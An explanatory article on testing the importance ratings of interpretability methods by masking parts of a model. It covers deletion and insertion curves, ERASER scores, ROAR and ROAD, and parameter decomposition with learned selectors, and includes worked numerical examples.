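# Testing feature importance by masked reconstruction, and how training can game the test

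## What does it mean to test importance by masking?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It computes the output using many stored numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Its builders can therefore read every number in it and still not know why it labelled a picture "cow". Interpretability researchers try to explain such outputs, and much of their work consists of methods that rate the importance of pixels in an image, words in a film review, or pieces of the network itself.

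An importance rating can be wrong, and the obvious way to test it is to remove the feature it rates. If a method rates the grass behind a cow as irrelevant to the label, we can paint over the grass and run the network again. If the label changes to "dog", the grass mattered. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 published explanation methods are built on this kind of removal. They identified it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether something matters by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

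### Parts, masks and masked runs

The *target model* is the trained network whose behaviour we want to explain. Its weights stay fixed during the test. A *part* is anything that receives an importance rating. It can be an input feature (a pixel, a word), an internal activation (a number the network computes between input and output), or a piece of a weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights, which can be written as a sum of simpler tables).

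An *importance value* is the rating an explanation gives a part, here a number from 0 to 1. A *mask* is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one per part, that sets how much of each part stays in a particular run of the model: 1 keeps the whole part, 0.5 keeps half, and 0 removes it. The two are easy to confuse because the simplest test uses the importance values as the mask, but the same explanation can be tested with many masks. If an explanation gives three parts the values 1, 0 and 0, then the masks (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1) all test it, because a part that makes no difference should make none whether it is removed, half kept or fully kept. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which masks pieces of the weight matrices of a small language model, bases its method on this distinction.

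A masked run feeds the target model an input, scales each part by its number in the mask, fills in what is missing, and records the output.

### What replaces a removed part

An image classifier built for 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 numbers and cannot run if any are missing. Removing an input feature therefore usually means substituting something for it, called the *replacement value*. If m is the mask's number for a feature, the model receives m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (replacement value). For example, if a pixel has brightness 200, m is 0.25 and the replacement value is 100, the model receives 50 + 75 = 125.

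The simplest way to mask a feature is to set it to zero, as several of the methods catalogued by Covert and colleagues do. Zero is not neutral, though. In most image formats it means black, so zeroing a stretch of night sky changes nothing, while zeroing a stretch of snow adds a black patch that the target model may react to. Other methods replace the feature with a fixed default, such as its average over the data, or blur the region, or use a second network to fill in something plausible. Still others take the value from another input and average the results over many such replacements. These values can come from any input, which may produce a patient record with an age of six and thirty years of employment, or only from inputs that agree with the features still in place. Covert and colleagues argue that only the second option is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It is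 also harder to carry out, because it requires estimating which values go together.

A masked internal activation can similarly be set to zero, the mean, or a random value. Masking pieces of a weight matrix is simpler because the pieces add up to the matrix, so a removed piece contributes nothing to the sum. Bushnaq and colleagues count not having to pick a replacement value for activations as an advantage. But zeroing some of the weights is still a choice, and it can push later layers into states that never occur when the whole network runs.

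### Measuring the difference

A *masked reconstruction score* is any measure of how closely the masked model's output matches the target model's. In practice researchers compute an error, so lower is better. The target model's output is the reference even when it is wrong. If the target model mistakes a cow for a dog and the masked model correctly identifies the cow, the reconstruction has failed.

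Two error measures cover most of the literature.

*Mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, suits outputs that are plain numbers. If the target model outputs 3 and 1, and the masked model outputs 2 and 1, the error is (1² + 0²) / 2 = 0.5.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* suits models that output probabilities, such as a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. It sums p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the target model's probability for an answer and q is the masked model's. If the target model gives two answers 0.5 each and the masked model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Identical probabilities give 0. The divergence grows without limit as the masked model's probability approaches zero for an answer to which the target model assigns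 a high probability, whereas a mean squared error between probabilities can never exceed 1.

Now a complete case, small enough to do by hand. The target model adds three contributions, 4, 1 and 0.1, and outputs 5.1. An explanation rates the first as important and the other two as unimportant. With zero as the replacement value, the mask (1, 0, 0) gives an output of 4, which misses by 1.1, a squared error of 1.21. Some other masks give these results:

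| Mask | Output | Difference from 5.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.1 | 4.0 | 16 |

An error of 1.21 is the lowest available for an explanation that may keep only one part. The top row has an error of zero, but it keeps every part, so it doesn't show which ones matter. An error should therefore be judged together with the number of parts kept, and most methods keep that number small with a limit or a penalty.

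The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that the second and third contributions are always 1 and 0.1, whatever the input, while the first varies around an average of 3.5. If we replace removed parts with their averages instead of zeros, the mask (1, 0, 0) gives 4 + 1 + 0.1 = 5.1, a perfect reconstruction, even though the model and the explanation are unchanged. Replacing a part with zero tests whether the output depends on that part at all, whereas replacing it with its average tests whether the output depends on the part's difference from that average.

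### Parts that come ready-made, and parts that a method must find

In the sum above, the three contributions were already listed. Pixels, words and neurons are likewise known in advance. An *attribution* method takes such a list as given and only assigns an importance value to each item.

A weight matrix has no such natural divisions. Ready-made units, such as single neurons or whole layers, often do not match single, intelligible computations, which is the reason Bushnaq and colleagues give for looking for other units. *Decomposition* methods learn the parts as well as their importance. In the recent work these parts are *subcomponents*, very simple matrices that sum to a weight matrix of the target model. Goodfire, the company behind that work, illustrates the aim in its plain-language *Paper Summary* with a model whose weights hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt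 where the fact isn't needed, it should be possible to remove it from the weights without harm.

Decomposition leaves far more room for adjustment than attribution does. If only the total of 5.1 is fixed, a method could divide it as 4 + 1 + 0.1, as 5.1 + 0 + 0, or as 10 − 4.9 + 0. Keeping only the first part then gives an error of 1.1, 0, or 4.9. The error depends as much on how the total is divided as on the ratings, so a procedure designed to reduce the error can do so by changing the division.

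### Selectors

One way to compute importance values is to try every mask, but three parts already allow eight all-or-nothing masks, and the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image allow 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Methods that work input by input therefore sample or search, but are still slow. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, report that SHAP, a popular attribution method that averages over many removals, takes around 27 seconds for one image of that size. At that rate, processing the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of such images, one at a time would take nearly nineteen days.

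One way to avoid this is to train a second network, a *selector*, which takes an input, or the target model's activations on it, and outputs an importance value for every part in a single forward pass. The expensive computation is then done once, during training. On a table of census records with 13 features, the survey by Chuang and colleagues reports that SHAP takes about one second per record and a trained network takes 0.00015 seconds, which is several thousand times faster. The trained network was less accurate, with an error of 0.007 against the exact values, compared with 0.0021 for SHAP. The network learns what explanations look like in general instead of working out each case afresh.

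Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019) give a simple early example in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*. They froze the weights of a trained image classifier. A selector read the 256 activations just before the classifier's final decision and produced a mask the same size as the image. They multiplied the image by the mask (so the replacement value was zero) and sent the result through the whole classifier again. They trained the selector to keep the prediction accurate, with a penalty that kept the mask's values small. Selectors have since grown, and Bushnaq and colleagues use an eight-layer network for a four-layer target model. It outputs 38,912 importance values for every position in a text.

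Covert and colleagues' catalogue includes Zeiler and Fergus, who blanked out regions of images in 2014, and Fong and Vedaldi, who blurred them in 2017. Also in 2017, Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce the masks. Other researchers applied learned masks to the insides of networks. From 2025, parameter decomposition applied the idea to learned pieces of weight matrices, first with random masks and then, in 2026, with masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. Most recently, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a small language model that handles CSS, the styling code of web pages, with about 7% of the computation used to decompose the full model.

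### A measurement or a training loss

Researchers can use masked reconstruction error to measure an explanation that some other procedure has already produced, or they can use it as the *loss*, the number that training adjusts the selector (and, in decomposition, the parts) to reduce. The formula is the same, but a low error can be much weaker evidence when it was the loss. If nothing was optimized to lower the error, a low value is hard to explain unless the explanation captures something about the target model. But a low error is expected after training to reduce it, as long as training had some way to do so, and that way may not have involved *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the target model actually computes.

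In experiments by Phillips and colleagues, one target model predicted how well chemical compounds dissolve, with a typical error of 0.846 on test compounds. With the selector's masks in place, the error fell slightly, to 0.831. The gain is tiny and the data set small, but a masked model that reproduced the target model exactly would have had the same error, so this one was a somewhat different predictor. Some of the predicting may have moved into the selector, because its training rewarded accurate answers. In 88% of cases, the highest-rated symbols were atoms that chemists associate with dissolving or failing to dissolve. This is better evidence because it comes from outside the training, but it measures agreement with chemistry rather than what the target model computes.

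Testing on fresh inputs guards against a selector that has memorised its training examples, but it does not make the error a valid measure of importance once the selector has been trained to lower it. The same selector chooses the masks for the fresh inputs, so any general way it has learned of lowering the error can still work there.

In their advice to users of their method, Bushnaq and colleagues say they monitor the error when the importance values are used directly as the mask. They consider this error a useful indicator only because they keep it out of the training loss. If it were included, they write, almost perfect reconstruction would be "trivial to achieve" and would not show that the decomposition had captured any more of the target model's computation.

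## How are the scores computed for input features?

The scores for input features were first used only as measurements. Researchers had several methods for drawing a *heatmap*, which colours each pixel of an image by its importance value, and the methods disagreed. Choosing the most sensible-looking heatmap doesn't show which one is right, because a heatmap that highlights a cow will look sensible to a viewer even if the target model relied on the grass.

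### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a test that uses only the order in which a heatmap ranks the regions of an image. The experimenter removes the top-ranked region and runs the target model, then removes the second region as well and runs it again, and continues for L steps. Write f(0) for the model's score for its original answer on the intact image, and f(k) for the score after k removals. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average fall:

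AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(0) − f(k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

The experimenter then averages the drop in the model's score over many images. A good ranking makes the score fall sharply in the first few steps, which gives a large AOPC.

Suppose an image has four regions and the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. Two heatmaps might produce these (invented) probabilities as the regions go:

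| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Poor order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

The last column is the *deletion* score from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). *RISE* plots the probability against the fraction of the image removed and takes the area under the curve, so lower is better. Its *insertion* score instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

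Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area, with random noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the layers and divides it among the neurons that contributed, had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Heatmaps made from gradients (how much the output would move if a pixel changed very slightly) had a lower AOPC than a random order on one collection. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspected that its gradients meant little on images unlike its training data. Researchers later had the same doubt about the test itself, because images with patches of noise are also unlike the training data.

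For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, because a classifier may label an oval patch restored on a plain grey canvas as a balloon, and blurring makes such errors rarer. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, their own explanation method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion for one classifier. LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, did worse on both, scoring 0.122 and 0.694. RISE computes importance by averaging thousands of random masks, each weighted by the probability the classifier gives under it, which perhaps explains why it does well on tests that also use masked images.

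According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the insertion curve favours spread-out heatmaps, which bring in useful secondary detail early, while the deletion curve favours sharp ones. The paper attributes this difference to deletion starting at the real image and staying near it for the first steps, while insertion starts at an arbitrary baseline far away. The paper prefers deletion for this reason.

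### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, the usual pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The words that an explanation picks out are its *rationale*. Let p be the probability that the target model gives to the class it predicted from the whole text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

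sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because taking away the right words should hurt. Low sufficiency is good, because the right words alone should be enough.

Take the sentence "The film is slow but the acting is superb throughout", which a model rates positive with probability 0.90. An explanation ranks "superb" first and "acting" second. With invented probabilities for the masked runs, rationales of one, two and five words give:

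| Rationale | p(rationale alone) | p(text without it) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| acting, superb | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| but, acting, is, superb, throughout | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The plain averages are 0.03 for sufficiency and 0.63 for comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues average over rationales of different lengths in much the same way, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text. An explanation that ranked "film" first would score badly. If the model gives 0.55 when "film" is the only word left and still gives 0.90 when "film" is removed, the sufficiency is 0.35 and the comprehensiveness is 0.

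A rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness when a text repeats itself. If a review contains "superb" twice, either one may be enough for the model, so a rationale with only the first has good sufficiency. But removing the first changes the model's output little, because the second is still there, so comprehensiveness is poor.

Sufficiency is close to a masked reconstruction error with the rationale as the mask, but it keeps its sign. The five-word rationale above leaves out "slow", which makes the model more confident than it was on the full sentence, so its sufficiency of −0.05 counts as better than an exact match. This matters when someone searches for rationales with low values. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did so in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. On a collection of medical trial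 reports, the rationales they found had an average sufficiency of −20.76 percentage points, meaning the model was far more confident in its answer when it saw only selected fragments than when it saw the whole document.

DeYoung and colleagues also report the scores of a random ranking for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for the random ranking. The researchers also compared the rankings with evidence that people had marked. Attention weights, the numbers a model uses to weigh words when combining them, matched this evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing the words with the highest weights affected the model's predictions less (a comprehensiveness of 0.129).

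### Lost information or a strange input?

All of these scores assume that the output changes because the mask removed information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

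Researchers call such an input *out of distribution* because it is unlike the data the model learned from. Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether a drop is caused by the strange input or the lost evidence.

Hase and colleagues think this argument needs repair. They point out that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model trained on inputs like the masked one would be a different model. Their own objection is that people take an importance value to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers used to start training.

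They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the experimenter replaces it with MASK, a placeholder that never appeared in this training. The word's importance is the model's positive probability for the word minus its positive probability for MASK, but no training example showed the model what the second probability should be. If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and one training run happens to give MASK 0.5, "good" has an importance of 0.4. If another run gives MASK 0.9, "good" has an importance of 0, even though both models give the word the same probability.

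Some replacements are less strange to a model than others. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of two kinds of language model in five ways, and took the remaining accuracy as a sign of how familiar the masked text was. Accuracy stayed highest when they inserted MASK or blocked the model's attention to the removed words. It fell further when they cut the words out of the text or zeroed the numbers that represent them. Averaging the model's outputs over plausible words proposed by a second language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This result is awkward for Covert and colleagues' view that plausible replacements are the principled ones, though accuracy is a crude sign of familiarity here, because a fluent substitute can introduce false evidence and legitimately change the model's answer.

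Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and between 50 and 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six collections, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness then dropped, by as much as 24.16 points for explanations found with the same search method. They take this as a sign that the unfamiliarity of masked inputs had inflated the earlier scores, since it is easy to find a few deletions that disrupt the predictions of a model not trained on such inputs. But the new training also teaches a model to answer from whatever words remain, so the scores may have dropped because the model now depends less on any particular words. The remedy has to be in place before the model is trained, so it can't help someone who must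 explain a model already in use.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and train new ones. Their procedure, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked fraction of each image's pixels with the average colour. It then trains a fresh network on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Better heatmaps should lead to lower accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, any drop should come from the missing information rather than from unfamiliar grey patches.

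Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating importance on three image collections, removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels. They also ran a reverse version that kept the top pixels. In total, they made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each. Three popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). All three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help either. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the values.

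Besides taking computing time, retraining produces a different network from the one whose heatmaps are being evaluated, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information, in which case accuracy won't drop until every copy of that information is removed.

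Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration raises a more serious doubt about whether ROAR shows which features the fitted model uses. They generated data with 16 features, of which four carry the label, and fitted a linear model. They then scored the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. When they removed the top-ranked features without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But the formula for the data adds a shared noise term to all 16 features, so a linear model has good reason to use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. The fitted model may well depend on those features even though they carry nothing about the label on their own, so ROAR quite possibly gives the wrong answer about the model while giving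 the right one about the data.

### ROAD: when the shape of the mask gives the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues worked out how much this matters.

They imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, and ROAR paints it grey. The grey patch is always on the side where the object was, so the retrained network can predict the class from the patch. Accuracy stays near 100%, so ROAR gives this good heatmap the worst possible score.

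To separate the two sources of information, Rong and colleagues use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the picture after filling,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixels give about the class once the mask is known. The test is meant to measure only this term. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would still add once the filled picture is known. In the left-or-right example, the background is useless, so the first term is 0, and the mask determines the class, so the second is 1 bit. Grey paint shows exactly where the mask was, so the third term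 is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling were invisible, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, as it should be.

Then they measured the leak on real heatmaps. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they trained a network on nothing but the masks, as black-and-white patterns with no picture content. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one heatmap method, against 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. Nobody had designed these heatmaps to carry the class. (A trained selector can learn to do so, which is a matter for a later section.)

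To make the filled holes harder to spot, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours all have brightness 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100 before the noise is added. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. A network trained to spot the replaced pixels made far more mistakes with this filling than with grey.

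Rong and colleagues compared eight heatmap methods, removing the most important pixels first and then, separately, the least important first. A sound test should rank the methods similarly both ways. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Comparison | Fixed colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
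| Most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now hardly changed the ranking, so the resulting test, *RemOve And Debias* (ROAD), omits it. This cut the time to score one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. It also means the test uses the original target model again, which answers the most basic objection to ROAR.

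The rankings changed a good deal with the fill method. With a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods when the most important pixels were replaced first, and the best when the least important were replaced first. With neighbour filling, it was the best in both orders. Someone choosing a method from the older scores could have rejected it because of the fill colour. Still, agreement between two versions of a test shows only that they are consistent, and both can share a bias.

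### Corrections since ROAD

ROAR and ROAD do appear to share a weakness. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo smoothed finished heatmaps. Smoothing uses neither the target model nor the image, so it cannot add any information about how the model works. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A second kind of smoothing improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

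Smoothing adds no information to a heatmap, but it might remove noise and so make the top pixels a better guide to the model. Some of the differences were also small. Song and colleagues have a cleaner comparison, which uses random masks that contain no information about the model. They removed 90% of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed one solid rectangle. That difference is larger than most differences between real methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the losing methods removed scattered pixels. Those two methods may have won partly because of the shape of their masks. A fairer baseline would be random masks that are as clumped as the heatmap under test.

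Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve even as an explanation stops depending on the model at all. For example, an image might have two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and a label equal to the first pixel's value. Half the models being tested rely on the first pixel, and half mistakenly rely on the second. A faithful explanation identifies the pixel each model uses. When that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, but the retrained network can still get the label from the first, so the faithful explanation scores badly. An explanation that names the first pixel for every model gets a perfect score.

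AOPC scores are hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest AOPC an explanation can reach depend on the target model. If one model's confidence never falls below 0.5 however many words are removed, and another's falls to 0, equally good explanations will get very different scores. The ERASER results suggest the same problem: a random ranking had a sufficiency of 0.005 on one collection and 0.487 on another, but the models also differed. *Normalized AOPC* corrects for this by rescaling each score by the limits for the model in question. Finding those limits takes a lot of computation because they depend on the best and worst orders of removal, and even ten words can be removed in 3,628,800 orders.

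*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a replacement score, meant to remain reliable even though masked inputs are unusual, and a way to test such scores. The test adds increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method, so that the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance, and then checks whether a score recovers that ranking. The paper reports that its score does this better than earlier ones on images, time series and text. This is a much better check than agreement between two scores, but it covers only the kind of fault it introduces, so a score that detects added noise may still rank smoothed explanations incorrectly.

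ROAR is still widely used as a benchmark, according to Song and colleagues, and none of the corrections addresses all of these faults. Scores for input features are therefore most informative when they are used to compare explanations of the same model, with the same replacement values and the same number of features removed, and are reported alongside a random baseline.

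## How are the scores computed for pieces of a network's weights?

Pixels and words come ready-made, but *parameter decomposition* methods have to divide a weight matrix into pieces before they can rate them.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. Take a small one that receives two activations, a and b, and outputs two numbers, 2a and a + 3.1b. Written as a table, with one row per output, it is

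W = [2, 0; 1, 3.1]

The simplest kind of matrix is a *rank-one* matrix, which is defined by two lists of numbers, a read list V and a write list U. It reads a single number from the incoming activations by multiplying them by V item by item and adding up the results. It then multiplies U by that number, which writes the number along one fixed direction in the output. For activations (a, b), a matrix with V = (1, 0) and U = (2, 1) reads a and writes (2a, a). A matrix with V = (0, 1) and U = (0, 3) reads b and writes (0, 3b).

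These two rank-one matrices add up to [2, 0; 1, 3], which is W except for a missing 0.1 in the last place. In general,

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each UVᵀ is a *subcomponent* and Δ, the *Delta-component*, is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition. But Δ need not be rank-one, so it could hold a great deal of the model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by penalising its size and by fixing its importance at 0, which means that the model should always work without it.

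If the activations are (1, 0), the second subcomponent reads 0 and writes nothing, so we can remove it without changing the output. If they are (0, 1), we can remove the first instead. Importance must therefore be computed separately for each input. In a language model, it must also be computed for each position in the text, because the model applies the same matrices to every *token* (a word or piece of a word).

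### From copies of the whole network to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network. For each input, they estimated every part's importance from gradients, ran the network with only the k highest-rated parts, and trained those parts to reproduce the target model's output. They also trained the parts to be simple and to add up to the original weights. They call the second property "faithfulness", but parts can have it without reflecting how the model computes anything.

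APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it was hard to apply beyond them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) give three reasons in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. First, each part takes as much memory as the whole network. Second, APD works only within a narrow range of settings, and the user has to choose k, the number of parts in use, without knowing the right value. Third, gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

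Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one subcomponents, which need far less memory. In the language model discussed below, researchers split matrices containing about 28 million weights into 38,912 pieces. Storing the pieces as full-size parts would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, but storing them as pairs of read and write lists takes about 121 million. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained selector, and tests the selector's ratings by removing random amounts of the subcomponents it rates as unimportant. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower without toppling it. In one test, the target model stored five features in a two-dimensional space. SPD started with 20 subcomponents, and training shrank 15 of them to almost nothing, leaving one for each feature.

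*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer network trained on a copying task and to part of the language model GPT-2. It warns that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused subcomponents. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to cover the weight matrices in every layer of a language model. VPD added adversarial masks to the random ones. Later that year, *Weights Read and Write Features* proposed another variant, which ties the pieces more closely to the model's activations.

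### What an importance value means

The selector gives each subcomponent a *causal importance*, g, between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the model's output. A value of 0.5 means we may remove up to half of it, and a value of 1 means we may not remove any.

This has to hold for every combination of removals. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both count as important.

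The mask formula follows from this definition. A subcomponent's mask m may take any value from g to 1, a range of length 1 − g. To pick a point in the range, start at g and go a fraction r of the way to 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1

| r | m if g = 0 | m if g = 0.5 | m if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

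The selector determines g, and the test determines r. The masked run then replaces each weight matrix with the sum of its subcomponents, each multiplied by its own m. The matrices differ from token to token because g does.

Suppose a subcomponent adds c to the output. With mask m, the output is off by (1 − m)c, which by the formula equals (1 − g)(1 − r)c. The squared error, averaged over random values of r, is c²(1 − g)²/3, which is smallest when g = 1. Training on this error alone would therefore push the selector to give every subcomponent a g of 1, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows with g.

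If the penalty is λ × g, the total is smallest at g = 1 − 3λ/(2c²), or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, a subcomponent that adds 1 to the output gets an importance of 0.85. One that adds 0.3 gets an importance of 0, although removing it shifts the output by 0.3. An importance of 0 therefore means that the effect was too small to be worth the penalty, and a stronger penalty would give more subcomponents an importance of 0. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that subcomponents lie on a continuous scale, and that the cutoff depends on how much accuracy one will give up for a shorter description.

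### The selector for a language model

In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny selector, whose only input was the number that the subcomponent reads from the activations. VPD has a single selector for the whole model. At each token position, it receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, 27,648 numbers in total. It can also use later parts of the text, whereas the target model can use only what came before. Looking ahead is useful because something the model computes at one token may matter only for a prediction several tokens later.

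The selector's published dimensions imply that it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it rates. It therefore has plenty of capacity for computation of its own.

### Five ways to set the mask

Suppose three subcomponents contribute 4, 1 and −0.5 to an output, with nothing left over, so that the target output is 4.5. The selector rates them 1, 0.2 and 0. Researchers can test these ratings with the following masks:

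| Type of mask | Mask | Output | Distance from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | (1, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Importance values used as the mask | (1, 0.2, 0) | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Rounded: 1 if g is above 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Rounded: 1 if g is above 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Random (here r happens to be 0.5 for all three) | (1, 0.6, 0.5) | 4.35 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | (1, 0.2, 1) | 3.7 | 0.8 |

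The *unmasked* run keeps every subcomponent whole and leaves out only the Delta-component. It tests whether the subcomponents add up to the target model's weights. It doesn't use the importance values, so any other set of subcomponents with the same sum would get the same score, even if those subcomponents were meaningless.

Setting r to 0 for every subcomponent makes the mask equal to the importance values. This removes as much of every subcomponent as its importance value allows, all at once, to test whether the important subcomponents are enough on their own.

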